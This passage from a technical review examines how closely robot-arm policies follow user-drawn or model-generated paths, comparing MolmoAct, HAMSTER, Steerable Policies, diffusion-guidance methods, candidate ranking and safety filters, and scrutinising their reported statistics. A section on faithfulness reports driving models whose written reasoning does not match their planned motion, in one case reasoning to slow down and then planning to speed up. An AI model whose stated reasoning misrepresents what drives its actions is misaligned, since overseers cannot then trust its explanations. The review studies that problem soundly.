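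It is less clear how often the robot succeeded. Lee and colleagues call the 75 per cent a success rate, but 75 per cent of 15 trials is 11.25. The figure is probably an average score, since their appendix awards 0.5 for heading towards the correct bowl, 0.85 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. An arm could score 75 per cent by following every line to the correct bowl but grasping and lifting it in only half the trials. It could also get that score by lifting the correct bowl in three-quarters of the trials and disregarding the line in the rest to go to the wrong one.

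The comparison with words may also have favored drawn lines, because MolmoAct had trained on this task with lines like those in the test, whereas the participants had to word their instructions differently from the training data. A user who knew the original wording might have done as well as one who drew a line. Each method had only 15 trials. If the scores were counts of successes, 11 against 6, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

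The two-bowl test shows that a sketch can change which bowl the robot picks up, but not that the arm follows the line, because every route to the correct bowl gets the same score. If a user drew a wide curve to the dirty bowl, the arm would still get full marks for going straight there.

In their discussion of limitations, Lee and colleagues say, without giving measurements, that the arm often follows the intended path within the image but moves towards or away from the camera imprecisely or in ways the user didn't intend. That is to be expected, since a flat line doesn't show depth, and the observation is encouraging for the two dimensions the line does show. But "often" could mean 60 per cent of runs or 95 per cent, and they don't say how far from the line an arm can be and still count as following it.

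They also point to a likely cause. When a user draws a line, MolmoAct skips its usual depth code and trace and predicts the action directly from the image with the line on it. Because the user's line doesn't replace the model's own trace, the two-bowl test can't show whether MolmoAct acts on the traces it generates, which people may inspect to see where the arm is about to go.

The result may also depend on unusually suitable training data. In half of the demonstrations for this task, the operators deliberately took less direct paths to the same bowl. (The main text gives a total of 100 demonstrations, but the appendix lists four groups of 50.) Most robot recordings don't vary the route to a destination in this way. Lee and colleagues believe that the variation helps the model learn how lines relate to motions, and they recommend collecting as many variants of a motion as possible. That seems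 sensible, but they don't report a version trained without the indirect paths, so we can't tell how much those paths contributed. Somebody who wants to steer the robot in a new task may have to record similar variants first.

### One path for the whole run

HAMSTER divides the work between two models. A vision-language model with 13 billion parameters takes a camera image and an instruction in words, and outputs a 2D path with marks for grasping and releasing. A much smaller policy then moves the arm, using camera images with the path drawn on them. The large model is slow, so it produces a path only once or a few times per run, while the small policy acts at every step.

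The paths are also coarse, but in a different way from MolmoAct's. Before training the large model, the researchers simplified the recorded paths with an algorithm that drops points close to a straight line between the points it keeps. A wide detour around a glass stays in the simplified path because its points are far from that line, whereas MolmoAct's evenly timed points can miss it.

The best evidence that the paths help comes from running the same kind of small policy with and without them. In simulated tasks with changes to things like lighting, textures and object sizes, *HAMSTER* reports success in 46 per cent of runs with paths and 35 per cent without. The researchers think this is because a policy trained on images with a path drawn on them learns to attend to the path, so changes in the background affect it less.

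A second comparison suggests more directly that the policy relies on the line. RVT-2, one of the two small policies the researchers used, redraws the scene from several virtual viewpoints, which can break up a line drawn on the camera image, so they built a version that receives the path as a separate image. From an unfamiliar camera angle, the version with the line on the camera image completed 4 of 10 runs, and the version with the separate image completed 9. From the familiar angle, they completed 7 and 10. If damage to the line caused the extra failures, the policy must have been using the line. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation. It is a reasonable one, but ten runs in each condition are too few to confirm it.

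Both comparisons measure task success. They would look much the same if the policy used only the marks for grasping and releasing, and chose its own way between them. (The comparison of flat paths with paths that include depth, in the later system 3D HAMSTER, has the same limitation.)

It is harder to establish how the policy copes with a wrong path. As with RT-Trajectory, the paths in training were always correct. In use, the policy receives the large model's predictions, which may stop short of the right object or lead to the wrong one. The policy has a depth camera, so it could plausibly correct a path that ends a few centimetres off. A path to the wrong object is more serious, because nothing in training taught the policy to disregard a path. If the large model produces only one path, the mistake also stays on the image until the run ends.

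A success rate doesn't show whether the policy followed a good path or left a bad one and completed the task anyway. HAMSTER's failure analysis wouldn't include runs of the second kind, because it covers only runs that failed.

A direct test would be easy because the small policy needs only an image with a line on it, no matter who drew the line. A researcher could put an apple and a lemon on the table, ask for the apple, draw a path to the lemon, and see which one the arm goes to. To test the route, the researcher could draw two paths to the apple with different curves and see whether the arm follows each one.

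### A path written as coordinates

A path can be written as text instead of drawn. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instruct the robot to move along a list of pixel positions, such as (35, 92), (70, 86) and (120, 110). Their VLAs, called Steerable Policies, also accept whole tasks ("put the carrot in the pot"), subtasks ("reach for the carrot"), simple motions ("move left"), single points, and combinations of these.

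The policies' training data came from an existing collection of robot recordings, which other models split into subtasks. Each subtask was given several commands, almost 2 million in total. A path command lists up to five positions the gripper passed through during the subtask. Coordinates run from 0 to 255, so if the image spans one metre of table, one unit is about 4 millimetres. That is precise enough for most household tasks, though the positions come from a detector trained on only 100 hand-labelled images.

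During training, a Steerable Policy can receive the same path command with any frame of the command's subtask, including frames in which the gripper has already passed the first few points. It is therefore trained on some paths that lie partly behind the arm, which should help with routes, whereas MolmoAct's training traces always begin at the gripper. But the Steerable Policy's training also includes no penalty for distance from the path.

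To find out how much these commands can achieve, Chen and colleagues had a person steer the robot. The operator could interrupt with a new command, but had to wait at least two seconds between commands so as not to control the arm directly. When the operator could choose freely among the styles of command, they completed nearly all the tasks. When the operator was limited to a single style, every style did better than the ordinary task description, but none was best everywhere.

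Paths and points worked best for tasks with objects not named in the training data. Simple motions worked best for tasks that depended on spatial relations, and were the best single style overall. Task and subtask commands were not the best in any category, but they were reliable for familiar steps such as reaching for a known object.

The result for paths is limited evidence of how well a robot follows a drawn route. Chen and colleagues discuss paths together with points, and a point such as "grasp the object at (120, 60)" doesn't specify how to get there. They explain the good result by saying that coordinates show the policy which unfamiliar object to handle, but this helps with choosing a target rather than following a route. The operator could also issue a new command whenever the arm strayed, so a completed task doesn't show how well the arm followed any one path.

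They then replaced the operator with models. In one set of tests, a vision-language model they had trained for this chose the commands, which sometimes included paths. The robot succeeded in 84.6 per cent of runs, compared with 50.5 per cent for OpenVLA, an open VLA that received only the task description. But the planning model issued a new command every five robot steps, so it could replace a five-point path before the arm had covered much of it.

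In another set of tests, Google's Gemini 3.0 chose the commands without special training. The researchers allowed it to give points but not paths, because it was poor at producing paths. The robot's average progress of 84 per cent is therefore not evidence about following paths. The results do suggest that a general-purpose model may understand a scene well enough to point at an object but still be unable to draw a usable route to it.

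When the robot was told in words to "move left" and its gripper was empty, the arm typically went left and down, towards an object it could pick up. If the gripper already held something, the arm might go left and up, towards a container. When told to open its gripper near a container, the robot sometimes moved above the container first.

Chen and colleagues explain this by correlations in the training data. When a recording shows an empty gripper moving left, the person controlling it was usually about to pick something up. The policy in effect averages over the tasks that would make sense of the command. If *k* stands for a possible task and *v* for the camera view, then

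P(*a* | "left", *v*) = Σ P(*k* | "left", *v*) · P(*a* | *k*, "left", *v*),

where the sum runs over the possible tasks. If an apple is the only object on the left, picking up the apple gets most of the probability, and the arm goes to the apple. If there is also a lemon, the arm may go to either.

The policy treats the command as evidence of intent. This often works better than following it literally, and probably explains why such vague commands did so well. But it would be a nuisance for someone who wanted the gripper to move 10 centimetres to the left and stay at the same height.

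A five-point path leaves the policy much less to fill in than a simple motion command does, so the policy may follow it more literally. Chen and colleagues noticed the effect mainly with simple motions and don't report how strongly it applies to paths. But the policy learned both kinds of command from the same recordings in the same way, so it could also shift a path that is unusual for the scene towards a more typical motion.

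### When the line and the words disagree

A good way to test how much weight a model gives a line is to make the line contradict something else. The two-bowl test didn't do this, because its instruction fitted either bowl. The line determined which bowl to use without contradicting the instruction.

A small change would make it a test of conflict between the line and the words. The instruction could be "pick up the clean bowl" while the line leads to the dirty one. The bowl the arm went to would show whether the line or the words had more influence in that situation. MolmoAct's training gives little reason to expect either result, because the line and the words in its training data always describe the same demonstration, so a model that relied on either could have predicted the right target.

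It is also unclear which result a user would want. If someone asks for the clean bowl but draws a line to the dirty one, the mistake could be in the sentence or the drawing. The sensible response would be to stop and ask, but a policy trained only to output the next action can't do that.

Chen and colleagues raise a related objection to MolmoAct: a user can't give it a line without also giving it words. The words can do harm if the policy misidentifies the object they name. In one run they describe, a planning model that could issue only subtasks in words sent the robot four commands to grasp a screw. The robot grasped an ear of corn twice and a mushroom twice. A Steerable Policy avoids this problem because it can take coordinates with no name attached. It also accepts commands that combine a name with coordinates, so a researcher could deliberately give it the name of one object and the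 position of another.

A sketch can also contradict the scene, for instance when the line runs through a glass or somebody moves an object after the user draws the line. The two-bowl test didn't involve this either. Researchers working on self-driving cars have tried something similar with plans in words. They added dangers to a scene and checked whether the stated plan and the planned motion both changed.

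### Agreement without influence

That work addresses a question that also arises for robots that predict their own path, which is whether the plan guides the action or merely matches it. Suppose that in 100 runs out of 100, a model given a camera image of the apple, the plate and the glass predicts a trace around the near side, and the arm then goes around the near side. The trace may have guided the arm. But the model may instead have produced the trace and the motion independently from the image, in which case the trace would predict the motion accurately without influencing it.

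An accurate forecast is enough for someone who only wants to know where the arm will go, at least in familiar scenes, but a user who wants to change the arm's route by editing the trace needs the trace to influence the arm. If the arm has long matched its traces, that user may believe that editing will work. But if the trace is only a forecast, the arm will keep going around the near side after the edit.

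Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, examine this problem in driving models that write out their reasoning before outputting a planned path for the car. They call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model arrived at its action, and they distinguish this from whether it improves the driving, which unfaithful reasoning can also do.

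Their strict definition of faithfulness depends on what would happen if somebody overwrote the plan. For a single plan *s*, an action *a* and an observation *o*, it amounts to

P(*a* | do(*s* = *s′*), *o*) = P(*a* | *s′*).

The "do" means that an experimenter replaces the model's plan with *s′*, instead of waiting for a scene in which the model would have produced *s′*. The right-hand side doesn't contain *o*, so the observation can affect the action only through the plan. If someone changes the plan from "keep to the lane" to "turn right", the car's planned path must turn right.

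Foutter and colleagues prove that, given a perfect judge of consistency, a faithful model must also be consistent, meaning that each step of its reasoning fits the step before and its action fits the reasoning. But a consistent model isn't necessarily faithful, because it can produce a consistent plan and still compute its action from the camera image without using the plan. Checking for consistency can therefore show that a model is unfaithful but not that it is faithful.

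The strict definition is too demanding for drawn paths, because a policy needs the camera to correct small errors in the line and to judge depth. A more reasonable requirement is that changing the line changes the motion in the corresponding way, while the policy uses the camera for whatever the line doesn't specify. Testing this weaker requirement still means overwriting the model's plan, because watching a model follow its own plans can't show that the requirement is met.

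The driving experiments show how much a model's planned path can differ from its written reasoning. Foutter and colleagues used an image model to add dangers, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 driving scenes. They then had Gemini judge whether the written reasoning responded to the danger, whether the planned path did, and whether the two matched. Their own model, trained with a reward for consistency, did best. Its planned path responded in 31.8 per cent of scenes and its reasoning in 18.2 per cent, but both responded and matched in only 7.6 per cent.

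Those percentages correspond to 21, 12 and 5 scenes, so in 16 of the 21 scenes where the planned path responded, the reasoning didn't properly account for it. The comparison with other models rests on very few cases. Foutter and colleagues report 1.6 times as many matching responses as for Alpamayo, an existing driving model, or about five scenes against three. In one scene with a cyclist, a model trained only for accurate driving generated reasoning that it should slow down, followed by a plan to speed up.

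Even if the reasoning and the planned path had matched in this test, that would not have shown that one influenced the other, because changing the scene can affect each of them separately. To find out whether the plan affects the action, an experimenter has to change the plan and keep the scene the same.

Lee and colleagues asked people to compare traces that MolmoAct and other models had drawn for 87 written requests. In more than 1,000 votes, people preferred MolmoAct's traces to those of HAMSTER's large model and two general-purpose models. This shows that the traces look sensible to people, but it doesn't test whether a robot arm follows them, because the voters only judged lines on pictures.

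### Swapping the model's own path

In the sketch swap described earlier, Wang and colleagues changed the plan but not the scene. Their models, called Proprioceptive Action Models, generate a sketch that the robot never executes. The network computes the movements from the sketch and the camera images together, so the sketch can influence them, but the network could still ignore it and rely on the images.

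A simulated experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why success rates alone can't reveal whether the sketch has this influence. The task was to push a T-shaped block onto a target, scored by the share of the target the block covered. A model trained without a sketch scored 0.69. A version that learned to predict a sketch but couldn't use it to generate movements scored 0.75, and one that could use it scored 0.79.

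So more than half of the improvement appeared even though the model generated its movements without access to the sketch. Learning to predict the remaining path presumably improved parts of the network that also help produce the movements. The sketch and the movements in that version would also tend to agree, because both come from the same images and demonstrations. This version clearly shows how a model could be helpful and consistent without acting on its plan. The three scores come from one training run each and vary by 0.02 to 0.07 between saved versions, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

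On real robots, the model with the sketch succeeded in 60 of 80 runs, and a comparable model without one succeeded in 38 of 80. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it is ambiguous in the same way.

The sketch swap directly measures how much the sketch influences the robot's predicted motion. In the task with two arms and a barrier, Wang and colleagues calculated how far changing the sketch or the noise moved the left gripper's predicted position at the eighth step. That step is about one second ahead, roughly as far as the robot goes before it makes a new prediction.

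| What changed | Shift in the predicted gripper position |
|---|---|
| Sketch, to one with a different route | 10.5 mm |
| Random noise | 8.5 mm |
| Sketch, to another with the same route | 1.5 mm |

Replacing the sketch with one of a different route moved the gripper seven times as far as replacing it with another sketch of the same route, so replacing the sketch doesn't have a large effect by itself. Sketches that passed behind the barrier also produced more backward motion. Both results are good evidence that the movements depend on what the sketch shows.

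The route's influence is moderate, however. If the route and the noise both changed at once and their effects were independent, the route would account for about 60 per cent of the average squared shift and the noise for the rest.

The control is also weaker than it first appears, because the two sets of replacement sketches came from different times in the run. Those with the same route came from the moment just before the tested one, while those with a different route came from a later moment. The sets may therefore differ in more than which side of the barrier they pass. For example, the arms may have had less of the task left to do at the later moment, so the sketches would show a different remaining motion. A tighter control would use sketches that pass on the original side but come from an equally late moment.

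All these figures come from one moment in one run, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't cover success in a live run or clearance from the barrier.

The swapped paths were also the model's own predictions. They specify the joints of both arms, which would be hard to draw with a mouse, and the model had been trained on sketches of that kind. A person's drawing would be two-dimensional, less regular and possibly unlike anything in the training data.

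MolmoAct would allow a similar swap with a path that people can draw. When it is instructed in words, it writes its trace as a few pairs of coordinates before it generates the action. An experimenter could let it produce the depth code, replace the coordinates with a path around the other side of the glass, and let it continue. If the arm changed sides, the trace would be guiding the motion, and a user who edited the trace could expect some effect.

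## What makes a robot keep closer to a drawn path?

Researchers can try to make a robot arm follow a drawn path more closely by changing what the policy learns, how it generates a motion, which of several motions the robot carries out, or what controls the arm.

### Penalising departure in training

*AnyUser* penalises departures from the sketch, which RT-Trajectory's training does not do. A program cuts the user's sketch into segments at corners sharper than 30 degrees and after every half metre. For each segment, the network chooses one of seven commands, such as going forward, turning by 45 or 90 degrees, or sweeping an area, rather than outputting small arm movements. Conventional controllers then carry out the command.

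Training minimises

*L* = *C* + 0.1 *K* + 0.05 *D*.

*C* is the usual behaviour-cloning loss, applied to the commands. *K* measures errors in locating the start, end and corners of each segment. *D* is the dynamic time warping distance between the sketch and the path the robot would take across a flat floor if it carried out the chosen commands perfectly. A simple simulation computes that path.

*D* adds up distances along a whole path, so it can matter even with a weight of only 0.05. If the simulated path is 10 centimetres off at each of 100 points, *D* is 10 metres and adds 0.5 to the loss. *C* would also be about 0.5 if the network gave each correct command a probability of 61 per cent.

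*D* can also differ between mistakes that have the same *C*. Suppose a route has six half-metre segments and the network chooses one wrong 45-degree turn. A mistake at the first segment leaves the simulated robot 2.3 metres from the end of the sketch, while the same mistake at the last segment leaves it 0.4 metres away, so *D* is much larger for the early mistake.

It is unclear how well this works in practice. Training adjusts the network in small steps, and a small step usually doesn't change which command is most likely. The simulated path and *D* then stay the same, which gives training no direction in which to improve. There are ways around this problem, but *AnyUser* doesn't describe one. It also reports no version trained without *D*, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributes.

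In simulated homes, the results depended heavily on how many corners the sketch had:

| Corners in the sketch | Task completed | Task completed within the tolerated band | Share of completed tasks within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% | 84% |
| 3 to 5 | 60.2% | 47.9% | 80% |
| 6 or more | 46.7% | 33.5% | 72% |

Even with the simplest sketches, the robot left the band in about one completed task in six. Small errors seem to build up along the route. In an audit of failures on the longest sketches, 58 per cent occurred in the final third of the segments. While the robot moves forward, the published control loop checks for obstacles and the end of the segment, but not the robot's distance from the line. The paper suggests adding a sideways correction in future work.

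The robot may also sometimes keep close to the path by coincidence. When the researchers withheld the sketch from the network, the robot still completed 20.2 per cent of tasks within the band, compared with 48.4 per cent for the full system.

Another test hints that following the line and completing the task can conflict. For the longest sketches, the researchers added 22.5-degree turns to the robot's commands and halved each forward step. The share of tasks completed within the band rose from 33.5 to 35.4 per cent, but the share completed at all fell from 46.7 to 45.6 per cent. Finer commands can match a drawing better, but they make the sequence longer, so errors have more chances to build up. Both differences are small and could be noise.

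In a study with 32 users, an expert rated how well the motion of real robots matched the sketch. The average ratings for four groups of users ranged from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5. These ratings are encouraging, but they can't be converted into a distance from the drawn path in centimetres.

### Pulling a motion towards the sketch

A sketch can also influence a policy that never saw one in training, if the policy builds its motions gradually.

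A *diffusion policy* does this by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps. For training, researchers add noise to recorded motions, and a network learns to predict the noise. In use, the network receives pure noise in the shape of a motion. If τᵢ is the noisy motion with *i* steps to go, and ε is the network's prediction of the noise, each step computes

τᵢ₋₁ = αᵢ (τᵢ − γᵢ ε(τᵢ, *i*)) + σᵢ η,

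where η is a little fresh noise and αᵢ, γᵢ and σᵢ are fixed numbers that set the size of the step. A policy that has seen both routes around a glass can produce either, depending on the starting noise.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, use this process to steer a finished policy without retraining it. They presented the method at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025. Their objective for a sketch *z* is

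ξ(τ, *z*) = Σ ‖*s*ₜ − *z*ₜ‖,

where *s*ₜ is the *t*-th position in the motion and *z*ₜ is the matching point on the sketch. If the sketch has a different number of points, they resample it evenly. Like the mean pointwise distance, this also penalises an arm that is merely late.

They compare six ways of using a person's input:

- *Random sampling* ignores the input and serves as a baseline.
- *Output perturbation* overwrites the start of the motion with the input, then lets the policy continue from there.
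- *Post-hoc ranking* generates a batch of motions and picks the one closest to the sketch.
- *Biased initialisation* starts from a noisy copy of the sketch instead of pure noise.
- *Guided diffusion* pulls the motion towards the sketch at every denoising step.
- *Stochastic sampling* applies the same pull, but repeats each step several times before moving on to a lower level of noise.

Guided diffusion replaces ε in the formula above with ε + βᵢ ∇ξ. The gradient ∇ξ is the direction in which the distance from the sketch grows fastest, so subtracting it moves the motion closer to the sketch. The *guide ratio* βᵢ sets the strength of this pull. Because ξ doesn't square the distances, the pull on each point is the same whether the point is 1 centimetre from the sketch or 10.

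### Why a sum of two distributions differs from a product

The policy defines a probability distribution *p*(τ) over motions τ, which is high for motions like those in the demonstrations. The sketch *z* defines another, *q*(τ) ∝ exp(−ξ(τ, *z*)), which is high for motions near the drawn line. According to Wang and colleagues, guided diffusion samples motions from roughly the weighted sum of *p* and *q*, while stochastic sampling uses roughly their product.

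Suppose someone carelessly draws a line straight through the glass. The policy's demonstrations went around it on the near side 60 per cent of the time and on the far side 40 per cent of the time, and never went through it. With invented numbers for the sketch, and both distributions weighted equally, the combinations are:

| Route | Policy | Sketch | Sum, rescaled | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
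| Near side | 60% | 10% | 35% | 33% |
| Far side | 40% | 30% | 35% | 67% |
| Through the glass | 0% | 60% | 30% | 0% |

Sampling from the sum sends the arm into the glass in 30 per cent of runs, because the sketch alone is enough to make that route likely. Sampling from the product never does, and the sketch still makes the far side more likely.

Both methods add the same pull to the policy's denoising, so the difference comes from how many steps they take at each noise level. Guided diffusion takes one step, while stochastic sampling takes a step, adds noise to return to the same level, and repeats, four times in the maze test. This repetition is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from a distribution by taking many small random steps, and it brings the samples closer to the product.

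Multiplying the policy's probabilities by the sketch's helps when a user draws a careless path, but it can also override a sensible one. Suppose 95 per cent of demonstrations passed on the near side, and the user draws a sensible route around the far side. The sketch must then favour the far side by more than 19 to 1 for the product to favour it too. If the policy gives the far side zero probability, no sketch can make the product favour it.

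### Closer to the sketch, and into the wall

Wang and colleagues measured the distance between sketches and motions in Maze2D, where a point moves through a simulated maze. They trained a diffusion policy and an action chunking transformer (ACT) on 4 million steps of collision-free movement between random places. ACT's motions varied little. They paired 100 places in the maze with sketches, some of which ran through walls, and generated 32 motions for each.

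| Policy | Method | Distance to sketch, closest motion | Distance to sketch, average | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Random sampling | 0.26 | 0.26 | 16% |
| ACT | Post-hoc ranking | 0.26 | 0.26 | 16% |
| ACT | Output perturbation | 0.26 | 0.26 | 35% |
| Diffusion | Random sampling | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Diffusion | Post-hoc ranking | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Diffusion | Output perturbation | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2% |
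| Diffusion | Biased initialisation | 0.11 | 0.14 | 6% |
| Diffusion | Guided diffusion | 0.11 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Diffusion | Stochastic sampling | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1% |

The distances have no stated unit, so they are useful only for comparison. The last three methods don't apply to ACT, because it has no denoising steps.

Biased initialisation and guided diffusion brought the average motion much closer to the sketch, but the collision rate rose from 1 to 6 per cent. Throughout their tests, Wang and colleagues found that a stronger pull towards the person's input tends to bring more collisions and failures. This is probably due to distribution shift, since a strong pull can produce motions unlike any in the demonstrations.

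Stochastic sampling gave the best trade-off of the six, cutting the average distance by more than half while the collision rate stayed at 1 per cent. The remaining distance isn't necessarily a fault, since a motion that exactly followed a sketch drawn through a wall would collide.

Stochastic sampling had some advantages in this comparison. It ran the network 40 times per motion, compared with 10 for guided diffusion, and its guide ratio was 60 rather than 20. The table reports only one setting for each method. But in a later kitchen test, raising the ratio made guided diffusion's motions incoherent, while stochastic sampling found the intended action, so a higher ratio probably would not have helped guided diffusion much.

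The other two tests measured whether the robot did what the person had in mind, not how far it was from a line. In a simulated block-stacking task, people drew three-dimensional sketches in virtual reality to show which block the arm should move. In a physical toy kitchen, they clicked on a point in the camera image or pushed the arm by hand.

| Test | Method | Did the intended action | Succeeded at some action | Succeeded at the intended action |
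|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, sketch | Post-hoc ranking | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Blocks, sketch | Guided diffusion, early steps only | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Blocks, sketch | Guided diffusion, all steps | 86% | 15% | 15% |
| Real kitchen, no input | Random sampling | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Real kitchen, click | Guided diffusion | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Real kitchen, click | Stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
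| Real kitchen, push | Output perturbation | 89% | 37% | 30% |

In the kitchen, "did the intended action" includes runs in which the robot tried the action and failed. Pushing the arm almost always changed what the robot attempted, but the attempt usually failed. Stochastic sampling had the highest rate of success at the intended action, 21 points above random sampling, but its overall success rate was 17 points lower. The trade-off seen in the maze therefore also appeared in the kitchen. Nobody drew a path in the kitchen, so these results don't show how closely a real arm follows a sketch.

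In the block-stacking test, switching the pull off for the second half of the denoising raised success at the intended action from 15 to 67 per cent, but the trade-off remained. In the examples that Wang and colleagues show, the motion curved like the sketch when the pull stayed on throughout. When the pull was on only in the early steps, the robot went to the right block in a straight line, like the motions in the training data. The early steps settle the broad outline of a motion and the later ones its details, so the robot kept the person's choice of block but lost the route. The higher success rate would mislead someone who drew the curve to avoid a glass.

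The first author's doctoral thesis, *Steering Robots with Inference-Time Interactions* (Wang, 2025), makes a similar distinction. It presents steering as a way to switch between separate skills, and a different method for editing continuous motions while respecting the constraints of a task.

### What later steering methods changed

Most later methods still apply a pull during denoising but change where it comes from. *VG-Steer* (2026) describes recent work this way and adds another source, distances between things in the scene, which it takes from a similar recorded demonstration. *DynaGuide* (2025) pulls the robot towards an outcome, using a separate model that predicts how the scene will look much later. Neither method pulls the arm towards a user's drawn path.

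*Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026) does use a path, which comes from a person's hand in a video. The method adds noise to this path *a*\* until it matches the current noise level, then mixes it with the robot's half-finished motion *x*:

*x* ← *w a*\* + (1 − *w*) *x*.

With *w* = 0 the person's path has no effect, and with *w* = 1 it replaces the half-finished motion entirely. The policy then keeps denoising as usual, so even *w* = 1 doesn't guarantee the finished motion matches the path.

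Adding noise to a path also destroys information about it, and the right amount is hard to find. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* by using flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies and use a fixed calculation to turn each set of random numbers into a motion. The researchers take a crude motion, such as one straight to the left, and run the calculation backwards to find the random numbers that would have produced it. Then they run the policy forwards from those numbers.

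Both calculations run in a limited number of steps, ten in one illustration, and the resulting small errors shift the motion towards ones the policy has learned, such as reaching down for an object. If both calculations were exact, the robot would get the crude motion back, so more steps should bring the result closer to the input and leave the policy less room to improve it. The shift helps someone giving rough directions, but it makes the robot follow a carefully drawn route less closely.

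These methods are designed to stay close to what the policy already does. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) argues that genuine steering has to reach beyond the policy's distribution of actions. This objection is reasonable when a user draws a sensible detour that the demonstrations never included. But the maze results show that unfamiliar motions are risky, since nothing in the demonstrations shows whether they will work.

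### Picking the best of five

Another way to use a path is to have the policy propose several complete motions and carry out the one closest to the path. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) applies this method, called post-hoc ranking, to large VLAs.

At the start of a task, a vision-language model uses the camera image and the written instruction to draw a path as a list of pixel positions, which then stays fixed. At each decision, the policy generates five short motions, and a program projects each one into the image and measures its distance from the nearest part of the path. The robot carries out the closest motion and repeats the process. Because the scoring is plain geometry, it takes less than a millisecond and would also work, with no other change, if a user drew the path instead of the model.

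Zhang and Shah report that choosing the motion nearest to a path raised success rates by an average of 12.6 per cent in simulation and 35 per cent on real robots. They don't report how close the arm stayed to the path, and the method could help just by filtering out erratic motions.

Selection fails when no candidate is close, as Zhang and Shah acknowledge. If each motion has a probability *r* of taking the drawn side of the glass, and the motions are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* candidates does so is

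1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ.

If each candidate motion has a probability *r* = 0.05 of taking the drawn side, the chance that at least one of five does so is 23 per cent. With 32 candidates it is 81 per cent. If *r* is 0.001, the chance with five candidates is only 0.5 per cent. If the policy never takes that side, extra candidates don't help. In the maze, ranking 32 motions brought the diffusion policy closer to the sketch but did not improve ACT.

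A robot that chooses again about twice a second, as Zhang and Shah's does, gets more chances than this. Repeated choices could move the arm gradually towards the drawn side until the policy starts to propose that route, or they could leave the arm hovering between two routes. In simulation, success stopped improving beyond about eight candidates, and the largest gains came on the hardest tasks. Zhang and Shah suggest that the policy proposes more varied motions when it is unsure. If so, selection has the least influence over the route when the policy is most certain.

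The robot also carries out the best candidate motion even when it is far from the drawn line. If the five candidates pass 12, 14, 15, 17 and 20 centimetres from the line, the robot chooses the one at 12, even if the person would have tolerated only 5. It would be easy to add a rule that stopped the arm in such cases.

Zhang and Shah also retrained policies on the successful runs that selection produced. The retrained policies succeeded more often at the same tasks, even without selection. But they don't take a path as input, so somebody who wants a new route still needs the selection step.

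### Taking the choice away from the policy

The surest way to keep a robot close to a drawn path is to have an inverse-kinematics planner, instead of a policy, track a three-dimensional path. A good arm adds little error of its own. The arm that *AnyUser* uses for wiping tables can return to the same pose to within 0.1 millimetres. But an arm controlled this way doesn't adapt to the scene, which is why the planner in Gu and colleagues' experiments did well only with accurate paths.

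A less drastic option is to keep the policy and add a filter that changes any proposed motion that breaks a limit. If the limit is 5 centimetres from the line and a motion would end 9 centimetres away, the filter moves its endpoint 4 centimetres closer. The policy can still correct small errors within the limit. But a motion changed by the filter no longer comes from the policy, so it may put the arm in positions that the demonstrations didn't cover.

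Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, adjust the random numbers a policy starts from instead of editing the motion it produces. Their policies turn those numbers into a motion in a single step, so many sets can be tried quickly. A program predicts where each motion would take the robot, adjusts the numbers to reduce any violation of set limits, and selects a motion that meets every limit over the steps the robot is about to carry out. If several motions qualify, it selects the one whose numbers changed least. The limits in their tests concerned obstacles and the gripper's orientation, but "stay within 5 centimetres of the line" has the same mathematical form.

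This search is more thorough than picking the best of five, because it actively looks for a motion that qualifies. But it can't find a motion that the policy is unable to produce, and the published algorithm has no step for when the search fails. The search would enforce a sketch only if the arm stopped when no qualifying motion was found, and only to the extent that the program predicted the arm's movement correctly.

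| Method | Adherence | Task success | If the motion would leave the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path penalty in training | Effect unknown, since no test removed the penalty | Effect unknown | Nothing stops it |
| Guided diffusion | Closer in the maze | More collisions in the maze | Nothing stops it |
| Stochastic sampling | Closest in the maze | No extra collisions in the maze, more failures in the kitchen | Nothing stops it |
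| Best of several motions | Closer if the policy proposes a close motion | Higher in Zhang and Shah's tests | The robot carries out the closest motion, however far it is |
| Search with an explicit limit | Untested with sketches | Untested with sketches | The program looks for another motion |
| Filter after the policy | Within the limit, if the filter works as designed | May fall, because the arm enters unfamiliar positions | The filter changes or blocks the motion |
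| Planner without a policy | High | Depends on how accurate the path is | The controller steers back to the line |

The filter is the clearest case of enforcement, though with a flat sketch it can enforce the line only within the image. The planner comes close, but if something knocks or blocks the arm, the arm can stray any distance from the line even with a controller steering it back, so the planner also needs a monitor that stops the arm at the limit. Pulling the motion toward the line during denoising does not enforce it, however strong the pull. Wang and colleagues note on their project's website that guided diffusion does not guarantee that a motion will still satisfy the original constraints, and stochastic sampling only makes violations rarer.

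## Can a sketch make a robot go around an object?

A controller that tracks a three-dimensional path will carry an apple around a glass if the path does. It is less clear whether drawing a detour will make a learned policy do the same, and there is little direct evidence.

Gu and colleagues show RT-Trajectory's arm tracing winding paths with several turns over a tabletop, although the training paths there were direct. A policy that used only the circles for grasping and releasing would not be expected to wind, so the pictures are good evidence that the line itself can shape the route. But the researchers give no success count, so we don't know how often the arm can follow such a path. They write that their demonstrations in new rooms took "little to moderate" redrawing of the sketches, and they mention no obstacles in the captions.

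One suggestion is that future sketches could express different kinds of constraint, such as telling the robot to follow the line more strictly near fragile objects. With only one kind of line, someone who draws a curve past a glass can't mark which part of the curve matters.

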